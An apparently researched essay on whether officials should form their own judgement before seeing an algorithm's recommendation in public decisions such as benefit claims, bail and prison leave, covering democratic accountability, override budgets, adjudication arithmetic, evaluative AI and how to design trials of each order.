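A defendant would have more trouble obtaining a judge's provisional view on bail. In the UK, for example, the right of access does not cover personal data that judges process in their judicial role.

The right of access also helps only if the note still exists. The AI Act will require agencies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. If the official writes her provisional judgement in the council's separate case-management software, that duty may not cover the note. The council could then overwrite "pay" when she changes it to "refuse", unless another record-keeping rule prevents this.

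For the baker, an ordinary benefits appeal may be more useful than any of these rights. A UK tribunal can decide for itself whether his brother lived at the address, and the council must normally give it the relevant documents. The tribunal can order payment based on the landlord's letter without deciding whether the refusal was automated. The provisional judgement would help him, but he could win whether the official or the algorithm judged first.

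Discrimination is harder to prove from one person's file. If officials switch from "pay" to "refuse" more often for claimants with foreign names, the baker's log shows only one of those switches. He would need figures from many claims, or help from a public body that enforces equality law. The amended AI Act lets such bodies request documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems, and those authorities can require the agency to provide it. If officials judged before seeing the algorithm's output, and the council kept their provisional judgements, investigators could compare these with the final decisions.

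## Does a human-first order make public decisions more democratic?

A human-first order gives front-line officials more influence over individual decisions. "More democratic" could mean that officials keep their discretion, that the people affected have a say in how the agency decides, or that elected bodies control whether and how the agency uses a system. The order of judgement directly affects only the officials' discretion.

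| Claim | What it would mean in the baker's case | What judging first changes |
|---|---|---|
| Officials keep their discretion | The official can pay him because she finds the landlord's letter convincing | She forms her view before she sees "refuse" |
| Affected people have a say | Claimants help to decide what evidence the council relies on | Nothing |
| Elected bodies are in control | Councillors can approve, change or stop the system | Nothing, although councillors could require either order |

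A right of appeal lets the baker contest his own refusal, but a say in how the council decides would go further and let him argue that it should stop using undated credit records for everyone.

Public control and official independence can conflict. Suppose councillors consult claimants and then vote for machine-first review because they want officials to treat similar claims alike. The vote gives the public more control over the system but leaves officials less independent. If the benefits manager instead introduces a human-first order without telling the councillors, officials become more independent without any increase in public control.

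### Weighing values that a score leaves out

The best democratic argument for having the official judge first applies to decisions that depend partly on contested values, such as prison leave. Suppose a prisoner asks for two days' leave to see his dying father. A risk score can estimate how likely he is to come back, but it can't determine how much risk the public should accept to allow the visit.

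*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare, describes front-line workers as "value mediators" who weigh the needs of citizens against the demands of policymakers. An official can ask the prisoner about his father and take the answer into account, even if the score's designers didn't think to include such a question.

Designers make value choices too, though these are harder to see. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems can turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score before anyone makes a decision. The Allegheny County tool, for example, predicts whether the county will remove a child from home, not how much harm the child will suffer. A screener who looks only at the score accepts that choice of target without considering it.

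A score can also change what officials focus on. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. An official who judges first can at least weigh the prisoner's family ties before she sees a risk score. This would plausibly protect her judgement, but the experiments Green cites did not test the effect of seeing the score later.

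An official who judges first may still not hear from the claimant. If she works only from the file, she knows only what somebody chose to put in it. A human-first order lets officials weigh values other than the one the score was designed around, but it doesn't change the target the designers chose for the score.

### Officials whom nobody elected

The baker didn't elect the official who handles his claim, nor did anyone else, and he can't vote her out. If twelve officials each decide how much hardship justifies an emergency payment, claimants in effect face twelve policies. A published rule approved by a legislature may be more democratic, because voters can read it, argue about it and elect people who will change it.

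Green describes a dilemma in courts, schools and welfare offices. The public wants officials to apply the same rules to everyone but also to respond to individual circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. He quotes a political scientist who says there is "no 'objective' solution" to how much discretion officials should have.

Whether a human-first order is more democratic depends largely on what the legislature has already decided. If the law sets an income limit, an official who pays claimants above it because she thinks the limit is too low is overruling elected politicians. But if the law tells her to help people in "exceptional hardship", the legislature has deliberately left that judgement to her, and she carries out its wishes by making it. A human-first order is therefore easier to defend on democratic grounds for hardship than for the income limit, although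 applying the limit still requires her to establish facts, such as whether the baker's brother lives with him.

The argument for rules is also stronger for software that applies legislation, such as the Dutch benefits system Avola, than for risk scores, whose weights a legislature will probably never have debated. An agency therefore can't claim that officials who follow a risk score are following the will of the voters just because the score applies the same formula to everyone.

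Programmers make choices even when they write software to apply legislation. In *Algorithmic Rule*, a book on AI in public administration, mainly in Sweden, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue that it would be naive to assume they can translate laws into code neutrally. One chapter concerns a school-placement algorithm that the city of Gothenburg miscoded. An official who notices that a program misapplies the law can use her discretion to protect what the legislature decided.

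### What an override costs, and who pays

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when officials override a rule. In each period, an agency has one place to give and two households that need it. The rule gives the place to the household that is worse off. A caseworker can override the rule if the other household would benefit more.

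The people in greatest need may not be the ones who would benefit most from help. A family sleeping in a car may be worse off than a family in an overcrowded flat, but a temporary home might do more to keep the second family housed in the long run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a council has one home to offer in each of 50 weeks. In half of those weeks, the less needy household would benefit more, by an average of six extra months of stable housing. If caseworkers can override the rule whenever this happens:

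Extra benefit = weeks × share of weeks in which need and benefit conflict × average extra months

That is 50 × 0.5 × 6, or 150 extra months of stable housing a year. But each year 25 households do not get a home that the rule would have given them, and each was the needier of that week's two households.

This is an improvement in the model because a month of housing has the same value whoever receives it. A council that chose to put the neediest first may have rejected that assumption. Suppose the needier family would gain four months from the home and the other family ten. If councillors value a month for the needier family twice as highly, its four months count as eight, and overriding the rule to house the other family is still worthwhile. If they value it three times as highly, the four months count as twelve, and the home should go to the needier family. A caseworker who overrides the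 rule is in effect choosing how much extra weight to give the needier family, and elected councillors have a better claim to make that choice.

Caseworkers also can't override rules without limit. Homes run out, managers ask questions, and explanations take time. Pokharel and colleagues represent this with a fixed number of overrides, which the caseworker has to ration. She should use one only if today's gain is at least as large as the value of saving it:

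Value of saving an override = expected future benefit with it − expected future benefit without it

Suppose the caseworker has one override left and two weeks to go. There is a 50 per cent chance that an override would help next week, and if it did, it would gain six months on average, so saving it is worth three months. If overriding the rule this week would gain only two months, she should follow the rule. But if the same two families applied in the final week and she still had her override, she should use it. A claimant could reasonably consider it unfair that the decision depended on the date, even though the caseworker had acted sensibly.

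The researchers prove that, under the model's assumptions, how often she should override depends on how the gains vary, not on their overall size. If every gain doubles, so does the value of waiting, and the best rate of overriding stays the same. If most gains are small but a few are enormous, she should save her overrides for the rare emergencies. If the gains are all fairly similar, she should use her overrides more steadily. Two offices with the same rule and the same number of overrides could therefore have good reasons to use them at different times, so variation between offices doesn't prove that officials are acting arbitrarily.

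The model assumes that the caseworker knows who would benefit more. A real caseworker may be mistaken, and then the needier family loses the home to one that wouldn't benefit more. The model also doesn't compare orders of judgement, but it suggests one way a human-first order could help elected politicians. The caseworker's provisional judgements would show the weeks when she disagreed with the rule but followed it to keep an override for later. Councillors could use this record to decide whether to change the rule or allow more exceptions.

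Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no algorithmic advice to override, so the researchers estimated their usual practice with a simple statistical model and counted departures from it as overrides.

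When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter instead of the transitional housing it would usually have received. The odds fell by 19 per cent for a typical increase in departures, which seems a sensible response to vacancies. The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. That would be harder to justify to a family that applied later in the week, but families who had waited over the weekend may have been in a worse position, and the researchers treat the pattern as descriptive. Discretion varied with the office's circumstances, but the records do not establish that any family received the wrong placement.

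### Approving the system before officials use it

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to take part in each decision. Green examined 41 such policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Ten of the documents concern two kinds of controversial American risk tools, so these numbers don't show how common each type of policy is worldwide.

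Green finds two flaws in such policies. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require, and the promise of that oversight makes faulty or unpopular systems seem acceptable. His example is the Austrian employment service, which promoted an algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

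A human-first order would make that description more accurate, since advisers would see the algorithm's assessment only after making their own. But it still wouldn't let jobseekers or voters decide whether the service should score people at all. Green argues that even perfect human oversight wouldn't solve this problem, and could worsen it by making the system harder to oppose. If residents object to facial recognition because they don't want the police to track them, having an officer study each photograph before seeing the computer's match wouldn't meet their objection.

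Green therefore proposes that agencies obtain approval before they introduce an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency first writes a report that justifies the system and provides evidence that any human oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body then reviews the report and must give its approval before the agency can use the system.

In the report, the agency has to consider whether a use of an algorithm is objectionable enough to ban outright. If it isn't, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness is judged by rigorous tests and by how open the agency is about how the algorithm works.

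| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps if research shows a benefit | People decide without it |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps if research shows a benefit |

The order of judgement matters mainly in the two cases where people decide with an algorithm's help. Green describes asking people for a preliminary decision as a promising design, but he would still expect the agency to show that it improves decisions.

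For the public review, he suggests adapting existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The council discusses the report at an open meeting, then accepts or rejects the proposal. American federal agencies follow a "notice-and-comment" procedure when they make regulations. They publish a draft, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

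These procedures give people different amounts of power. An agency that receives comments has to answer them but can still go ahead. The Cambridge council can stop a project by voting against it. But councillors could approve a long report without reading it, just as an official can confirm a recommendation without opening the file.

An obvious objection is that writing a report, testing the oversight and holding a public review would take staff away from other work, and a small council might give up on a useful tool. Green limits the requirement to high-stakes uses, which reduces this work, but decisions about benefits, bail and child protection would surely all qualify.

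The public may also lack the expertise to judge a technical report, and councillors may depend on advice from the same staff who want the system. Vinge and Fjaestad respond to a similar worry by insisting that democratic participation should never depend on technical knowledge. That is easier for some questions than others. The baker doesn't need to understand statistics to have a view on whether an old credit record should outweigh a landlord's letter, but he would need help to check a claim that the system is 94 per cent accurate.

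Turnout may also be uneven. People who rely on benefits may have less time to attend a council meeting than representatives of the companies that sell the software, and people who start work in the early hours are unlikely to come in the evening. Green accepts that strong public participation "remains an open challenge", and he gives no figures for participation in the procedures he recommends. Agencies could pay claimants for their time or invite a random selection of residents, but this would add to the cost.

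### What outsiders could learn about Avola

People can't take much part in reviewing a system if they know little about it. In the Dutch study, de Troya and colleagues tested how much people could learn from a city's algorithm register. They worked with four municipal employees, two advisers from civil society organisations, and two researchers from the ombudsman's office, which mediates disputes between residents and the city.

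Six of the eight took part in three-hour workshops about Avola. Each received a large printed map of the software, the people who used it and the bodies that supervised it. They added whatever was missing and marked what they didn't understand. The researchers combined the six maps and used them to work out how a claimant might wrongly lose a benefit.

| What the register entry disclosed | What outsiders still wanted to know |
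|---|---|
| Caseworkers make the final decision | Under what pressures they decide |
| The city had assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights | What the assessments found, who took part and whether they covered the current software |
| Residents can complain | How the city handles complaints in practice |
| Which data and laws Avola uses | How the software puts them into practice |

The civil society advisers expanded the map to include other ways to challenge the city, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They thought most residents would struggle to make a freedom of information request, but journalists and organisations like their own could manage one. An ombudsman researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". She and her colleague cared more about how a decision affected the resident than about how the software worked.

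The most important information about democratic control came from the municipal employees. They explained that the aldermen, the politicians who help run the city, had commissioned Avola and decide whether to approve such systems after hearing the results of the risk assessments. The aldermen answer to the elected city council. A resident who objects to Avola needs to know this so that she can put pressure on the right politicians.

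The researchers obtained the city's fundamental rights assessment, which mentioned "legal tests" before the software went into use but didn't explain what they involved. Such assessments should prompt discussion with residents and civil society groups, but the city lacked the capacity to organise this. The cost objection to Green's proposal therefore already applies to a much less demanding procedure.

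The study was small, and no benefit claimants took part. The researchers also used documents other than the register to prepare the map, so the study didn't test the register alone. But professional advisers still had basic questions even with a map and three hours, so most claimants would probably learn even less from the register entry alone. Having caseworkers judge before Avola would not have answered those questions. The city would have had to publish more, such as the assessments themselves and how often caseworkers depart from the software's advice.

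### What citizens say they want

Surveys suggest that people often like to have a human involved, but not always, and there are limits to what they would give up for it. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of options with randomly varied features. Researchers then compare thousands of these choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

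Participants chose between systems for processing work visas or parking permits. The systems differed in features such as cost, accuracy and how much information the public could obtain. The official's share of the decision ranged from zero to 75 per cent, and an algorithm accounted for the rest.

A 75 per cent human share made people more likely to choose a system for work visas and for parking permits that depended on where someone lived. But when permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion, people preferred to limit the human share to 25 per cent. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* takes this as evidence that citizens also worry about human bias, and favour AI where officials seem to have too much discretion.

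This result is a problem for the argument that people should weigh contested values, because deciding which carer most needs a parking space is a good example of doing so. But the two kinds of permit differed in both how much discretion the official had and the reason for granting the permit, so either difference could explain the result.

Human involvement also mattered less to respondents than cost and accuracy. It did little to make them accept a system with other faults, such as low accuracy. A human-first order is therefore unlikely to win support for a poor tool. The survey can't show whether people would prefer that order, because it described how much of the decision the official made but not whether she judged first.

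Opinions can also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants rated how likely they would be to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring. The researchers randomised which question came first.

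People who considered AI first became more worried about human recruiters, while those who considered human recruiters first became less worried about AI. A council that wanted public support for its algorithm could therefore get more favourable survey results by asking about biased officials first. The university's announcement doesn't give the size of the shifts, so it is unclear how much this would change the results.

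Even a carefully designed survey measures whether people accept a system, which is different from whether they can control it. Horvath and colleagues define acceptance as agreement that using AI is appropriate for a service. Someone can agree with that and still have no way to stop the agency from using the system if it later goes wrong. Participants in the study could choose only between two systems that both used AI. That was a reasonable way to compare designs, but an elected council must be able to reject both.

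Residents can also have control over a system without accepting it. Councillors might approve a system that most residents dislike, and residents could respond by electing different councillors. The baker could vote for a candidate who promised to replace the benefits software, even if nobody had ever surveyed him about it.

Surveys and elections can leave out the people a system affects most. The visa questions went to people already in the United Kingdom, but the decisions would affect people applying to work there. Applicants abroad usually can't vote in British elections either. Parliament could approve the visa system with public support, without anyone asking applicants what information the system should consider. To give them a say, the government would have to consult them directly, whether officials judge before or after the algorithm.

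## How should an agency choose, build and test an order?

An agency can use different orders for different questions. The baker's claim raises at least two, whether his household's income is over the limit and whether his brother still lives with him. Software can add up payslips faster than an official and with fewer mistakes, but the official is better placed to weigh a landlord's letter against a credit record. Once the public or its representatives have approved the system, a council could let it do the arithmetic and have the official judge whether the brother still lives there before she sees any recommendation.

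### Matching the order to the decision

| | Favours human-first | Favours machine-first or full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | Contested values, such as what counts as hardship | A clear rule, such as an income limit |
| Evidence | Letters and interviews that an official can assess | Facts that the system can check in reliable records |
| Effect of a mistake | Severe and hard to reverse | Small and easy to correct |
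| The system's accuracy | Uneven across types of case, or unknown | High for every type of case |
| Number of cases | Few enough for officials to read the files | Too many for officials to read properly |

Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar test before an agency automates a decision. Automation may make sense if the system is far more accurate than people, but not if the decision has to satisfy many criteria at once. They put court decisions in the second category because a ruling has to be fair, correctable and ethical as well as accurate.

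Severe harm is the least straightforward row of the table. The break-even model showed that having staff judge first can produce more wrong decisions if the system is much more accurate than they are. Severity is a better reason to pay for an additional judgement than to prefer the official's judgement to the machine's. It also matters which mistake is hard to reverse. A council can't undo an eviction, but it can usually recover an overpayment in instalments.

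If the law allows it, full automation may make more sense than machine-first review where the rules are clear and the records reliable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that people become less vigilant when the system they monitor rarely fails. An official who confirms hundreds of correct sums will probably miss the occasional wrong one, so the council could let the software decide and have her handle appeals and spot checks.

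No order of judgement will make up for a poor tool. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable chemotherapy for some cancer patients. Its providers relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many doctors didn't have the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough. A council whose system often fails on scanned letters should fix that fault before it redesigns the screen.

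### A locked provisional judgement

The basic human-first design has five steps.

| Step | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The system assesses the claim and stores its answer before the official opens the file | A language model that has seen her answer may copy it | The council pays to assess every claim |
| She receives the whole file, without a score or warning flag | A flag would tell her what the system concluded | She can't use the system to skip to the doubtful parts |
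| She enters "pay", "refuse" or "can't tell yet" and cites a document | Finding a document to cite takes some reading | Perhaps half a minute per claim |
| The software locks her entry, then shows the recommendation and its main reason | Nobody can overwrite her first judgement | She may defend it when it is wrong |
| She makes the final decision, and explains it if her first answer differed from the machine's | Switching takes as much effort as standing firm | More writing on disputed claims |

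The "can't tell yet" option is there because a forced guess could become an anchor of its own. Some officials would overuse it to reach the recommendation sooner, so the council should count how often each official chooses it.

Half a minute on each of 10,000 claims comes to about 83 hours, or just over ten working days. Officials would need more time than that to read files they currently skim, and if they can't read each one in twelve minutes, the council would have to lower its target of forty claims a day. The design is also unsuitable for emergencies. The EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision only in tasks that are not time-sensitive, which would exclude a call about a child in immediate danger.

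The EDPS presents the prior decision mainly as a way to detect automation bias. A council that can't afford to require one on every claim could therefore have officials lock in a decision before seeing the algorithm's output on a random tenth of claims, and count how often they then change it. But officials who only occasionally judge first might not behave like those who always do.

Officials also need to know when to distrust the recommendation. Agudo and colleagues want agencies to tell officials the system's error rate. The EDPS cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. The council could have new officials work through twenty old claims that the system got wrong, including several with scanned letters. If it showed them only failures, though, they might learn to reject good advice too.

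### Letting a third party settle disagreements

Judging first did not reliably protect people's final answers from a wrong rating, so Agudo and colleagues propose adding a third party. The official would judge first, the machine would give a second opinion to warn of possible errors, and an outside auditor or a committee would settle disagreements. They have not tested this, but simple arithmetic shows how many staff it could need and where it could fail.

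Suppose a council has 10,000 yes-or-no cases. Its officials are right in 70 per cent of them and its system in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent:

Both right = 10,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5,600

Both wrong = 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 600

Disagreements = 10,000 − 5,600 − 600 = 3,800

An adjudicator decides the 3,800 disagreements. If she is right in 80 per cent of them, she adds 3,040 correct decisions to the 5,600 that the official and the system both got right, and overall accuracy is 86.4 per cent. She never sees the 600 cases in which both gave the same wrong answer, so those errors remain.

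At forty cases a day, officials need 250 working days for the first judgements and adjudicators need another 95. The system alone would have decided 8,000 cases correctly, so the council spends 345 days of work to get 640 more right, or a little over four hours for each. That might be worthwhile for prison leave but not for parking permits.

Suppose that shared errors double to 1,200, while the official and the system are each as accurate as before. This could happen if officials learn to predict the system's answers, or if both rely on the same incomplete summary. Because the two disagree less often, referrals fall to 2,600 and the adjudicators save 30 days. But accuracy drops to 82.8 per cent, because fewer mistakes reach an adjudicator who might correct them. A manager could easily mistake the fall in referrals for progress.

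Disagreements can also fall for a good reason, such as better training. The last column of the table assumes that officials are now right in 80 per cent of cases and that errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors double | Officials improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5,600 | 6,200 | 6,400 |
| Both wrong | 600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Referred to adjudicator | 3,800 | 2,600 | 3,200 |
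| Final accuracy | 86.4% | 82.8% | 89.6% |
| Errors expected in a random check of 200 agreed cases | 19 | 32 | 12 |

The council needs the random check to tell whether a shorter queue is a good sign. The EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Like RisCanvi's agreement rate, that figure alone can't show whether officers judge for themselves. Checking a sample of the agreed cases could at least show how often the officers and the system were both wrong.

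Such checks usually happen after a decision has taken effect, and they don't help people outside the sample, as the EDPS points out. For refusals that could cost someone their home, the council could check the sample before it sends the letters. It should also check a larger share of the kinds of cases that the system handles poorly.

The adjudicator's accuracy matters too, and 80 per cent may be optimistic because disagreements probably include many of the hardest cases. If she is right in only 70 per cent of them, overall accuracy is 82.6 per cent with independent errors and 80.2 per cent when shared errors double. In the second case, the result is barely more accurate than the system alone, yet takes more than 300 working days.

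The council could keep the adjudicator's judgement independent by borrowing from the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks an important decision. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential version, in which the second person reviews the first one's answer, from a parallel version, in which two people judge without knowing each other's answers. An adjudicator working in parallel can't simply endorse one side, but she may not notice what the dispute is about. The council could therefore let her read both sets of reasons after she has recorded her own answer.

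The proposal leaves open whether the official may revise her judgement before a disagreement goes to the third party. Suppose she abandons 20 per cent of her right answers when the machine is wrong and corrects 30 per cent of her wrong ones when it is right. Letting her revise first would reduce referrals from 3,800 to 2,800, but it would raise unseen shared errors from 600 to 880 and lower accuracy from 86.4 to 85.6 per cent. A council with a backlog might reasonably accept these losses to save adjudicators 25 working days.

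### Evidence without a recommendation

An agency could also drop the machine's recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the process still centres on the machine's answer even when people must decide first, because the system gives reasons only for that answer. He proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people test their own ideas.

In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely without choosing between them. The doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma, and sees the evidence for and against it. The lesion's colour, its position on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then examine the other conditions in the same way before making a diagnosis.

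Le and colleagues built a version that calculates how strongly each piece of evidence supports an option:

Weight of evidence = log(probability of the evidence if the option is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A positive weight supports the option and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credit record lists a second adult in 60 per cent of households where one lives and 15 per cent of households where none does. The record's weight for "the brother lives there" is log(0.60 ÷ 0.15), or about 1.4. Suppose also that 2 per cent of households with a second adult and 40 per cent of those without one have a landlord's letter saying that the person left. The letter's weight is log(0.02 ÷ 0.40), or about −3.0. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up to about −1.6, which divides the odds that he still lives there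 by five.

The baker's official would see both items and their weights, but no instruction to pay or refuse. If the system couldn't read the letter, she would see only the evidence that the brother lived there, with its weight of 1.4. An incomplete list of evidence can mislead her much as a wrong recommendation would. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence for one house pointed to a medium price when the true price was high, and every participant chose medium.

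On the whole, evidence for every option did help in that experiment. Participants who saw this evidence gave the same answer as the model 53 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 74 per cent for people who saw a recommendation and its supporting evidence. They departed from the model's right predictions more often (24 per cent compared with 18 per cent) and took about as long. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that half of the predictions were wrong. At these rates, recommendations would have led to fewer mistakes if the model had been right more than about three-quarters of the time.

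In a later, less encouraging experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked people to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. One group could click to see evidence for and against. This did not significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially, even though they could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. An official with twelve minutes per claim may not click to see the evidence either. Le and colleagues had shown some evidence by default, which may partly explain why their participants used it more.

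Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that showing people evidence without a recommendation has a benefit that accuracy figures don't capture. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither seeing a recommendation nor seeing only evidence significantly changed overall accuracy. But people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI, while those who saw only evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI.

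People who received a recommendation and could also explore alternatives lowered their standard too. An agency therefore can't assume that adding a list of evidence cancels the effect of a recommendation on the same screen. Decisions took longer without the recommendation, averaging 48.5 seconds instead of 28.9. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result needs testing with officials.

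Evaluative AI suits decisions in which an official has the ability and time to assess the evidence. It can't determine how much risk is acceptable when a prisoner asks for leave, and Miller acknowledges that it does not help to determine people's values. He also accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. The technology is still at an early stage. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building it on formal models of argument, with several systems debating the options, but describes this as a long-term research programme.

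### Advice on request and machines that can't refuse

A council could hide the recommendation until the official asks for it. This saves time on easy claims and lets her concentrate on the file. But she won't ask when she feels sure, and she will make some of her worst mistakes then. If the baker's brother still lived with him and she had overlooked the credit record, she would see no reason to ask before paying the claim.

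She might also get into the habit of asking for the recommendation before she reads anything, which would make the review machine-first. Requiring a provisional judgement before she can ask would prevent this. To catch mistakes she is confident about, the software could show the recommendation unrequested in a random tenth of claims, and whenever the system has found a document that contradicts her answer.

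Under a one-sided rule, the machine may grant a claim or queue it for an official, but may never refuse it. Such a rule limits what the machine can do rather than when it is used. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to humanitarian aid: "the system may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone itself. The model ranks households and plans how to spend the budget, and a person makes the decisions. It has so far been trained only on invented data, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't show that the rule works.

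For housing benefit, the rule would treat wrongful refusal as worse than wrongful payment. Suppose the system grants 6,000 of 10,000 claims automatically and 2 per cent of those grants are wrong. At forty claims a day, the council saves 150 working days, but it pays 120 people who aren't eligible. The other 4,000 claims, including the baker's, go to officials.

As with any triage system, officials could infer from a claim's place in the queue that the system had rated it as doubtful. Mixing in 1,000 unlabelled clear claims would make that inference less reliable, but it would add 25 working days of work, and those claimants would wait longer for money that the system could have paid at once.

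A long wait can also amount to a refusal. A claimant who waits six months for rent money may lose his home before anyone decides his claim. The rule therefore needs a deadline, after which the council makes a provisional payment or a senior official takes over. Deadlines don't help when there isn't enough money for everyone. If the budget covers 300 households, the household that a system ranks 301st gets nothing unless a person changes the ranking. An official should therefore examine cases on both sides of the cut-off and some from the bottom of the list.

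One-sided rules are less suitable when either answer can seriously harm someone. A system that could close reports of child abuse but never open an investigation would be dangerous, and one that could only open investigations would send investigators to innocent families.

### Testing the order on real cases

A council can begin with a silent phase, in which officials decide benefit claims without seeing the system's assessments of the same claims. After several hundred claims, the council can estimate how accurate the officials and the system are, which types of claim each tends to get wrong, and how often both make the same mistake.

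The agency also needs to establish the right answers. Reviewers can check a fact by telephoning the landlord, without knowing what the official or the system concluded. Decisions about prison leave have no answer that reviewers can check this way, so the agency would have to rely on other measures, such as how often a panel agrees with the decision and whether it finds the reasons adequate.

The trial assigns each claim at random to machine-first or human-first review. If officials chose the order, they might use the faster one for easy claims and make it look more accurate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 83 and 86 per cent accuracy, the council would need about 2,300 claims in each order. Checking all 4,600 at twelve minutes each would take 115 working days and would probably be the trial's largest expense.

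Randomising claims alone has a weakness, because an official carries habits from one claim to the next. If she judges first in half of her claims, she may start to form her own view silently in the other half, and the two orders will look more alike than they would in separate offices. Raji and Liu calculate how far a similar habit, following a tool more readily the more often it appears, can distort a trial of whether to show advice at all:

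Underestimate = (sensitivity to exposure × difference between tool and judge) ÷ 2

Suppose the tool recommends cash bail 25 percentage points more often than the judge would impose it. Suppose also that, when they disagree, she would be 40 percentage points more likely to follow the tool if she always saw its recommendations than if she never did. A trial that shows her the recommendations in half of her cases would then underestimate the tool's full effect by 0.4 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or 5 percentage points. But a model in which judges have a limited capacity for high-risk warnings produces an overestimate, so an agency can't correct its results by always adjusting them in the same direction.

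Raji and Liu compare this with assigning whole decision-makers, so that one judge always sees the tool and another never does. Such a trial needs many more decisions, because officials differ from each other:

Design effect = 1 + (claims per official − 1) × share of variation due to differences between officials

If twelve officials each decide 400 claims and differences between them account for 2 per cent of the variation, the design effect is about 9, so their 4,800 claims carry only as much information as about 530 independent ones. A small council could compromise by having each official use one order for six weeks and then the other, with the starting order chosen at random. It would leave out results from the first week after the change, though some habits from the first order would probably last longer.

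Officials make serious mistakes too rarely for a short trial to measure them well, so the council should also plant claims with known answers. The EDPS describes a similar method in airport security, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they noticed. A council could rewrite old claims and attach a wrong recommendation, such as "refuse" on a file with a landlord's letter on page 14. One planted claim per official per day would be 2.5 per cent of their work and produce 720 test decisions from twelve officials over 60 working days.

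Some planted claims should carry a correct recommendation that most officials would initially doubt. Otherwise officials could do well on the test by rejecting every recommendation. The council should tell staff that planted claims exist, but wait until after the trial to give feedback unless it intends to make feedback permanent. It should never alter the recommendation on a real person's claim.

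For each claim, the council should log the initial judgement where there is one, the recommendation, the final decision and the time each step took. Overall accuracy is not enough, as Benk and Miller emphasise. They measure the standard of proof with a number called the criterion:

Criterion = −½ × [Z(share of true cases accepted) + Z(share of false cases accepted)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, and a lower criterion means that people need less evidence. Here are invented results for 100 ineligible and 100 eligible claimants under each order, where a "true case" is someone who should be refused:

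| | Ineligible claimants refused | Eligible claimants refused | Right decisions | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first | 70 | 10 | 160 of 200 | 0.38 |
| Machine-first | 85 | 25 | 160 of 200 | −0.18 |

Both orders produce 160 right decisions, but machine-first review wrongly refuses two and a half times as many eligible people. The council should make the same comparison for different groups of claimants, and check whether officials switch from "pay" to "refuse" more often for some groups than for others. For small groups, the trial can reliably detect only large differences. If 230 of the 2,300 claimants in each order belong to a minority, the accuracy of decisions about them would have to differ between the orders by at least about nine percentage points.

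The council needs separate measures for token entries. It can count judgements that officials enter within ten seconds, reasons they paste into many files, and planted claims for which they never open the decisive page. A rise in any of these over the trial would suggest judging first is turning into a formality. It might also mean the daily target is too high, so the council should ask officials before blaming them.

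The council should write its stopping rules before the trial begins. If managers look at the results ten times and stop as soon as a difference passes the usual 5 per cent test for statistical significance, they have nearly a one-in-five chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. They should set the number of claims in advance and compare accuracy only at the end, or use a stricter test for each early look.

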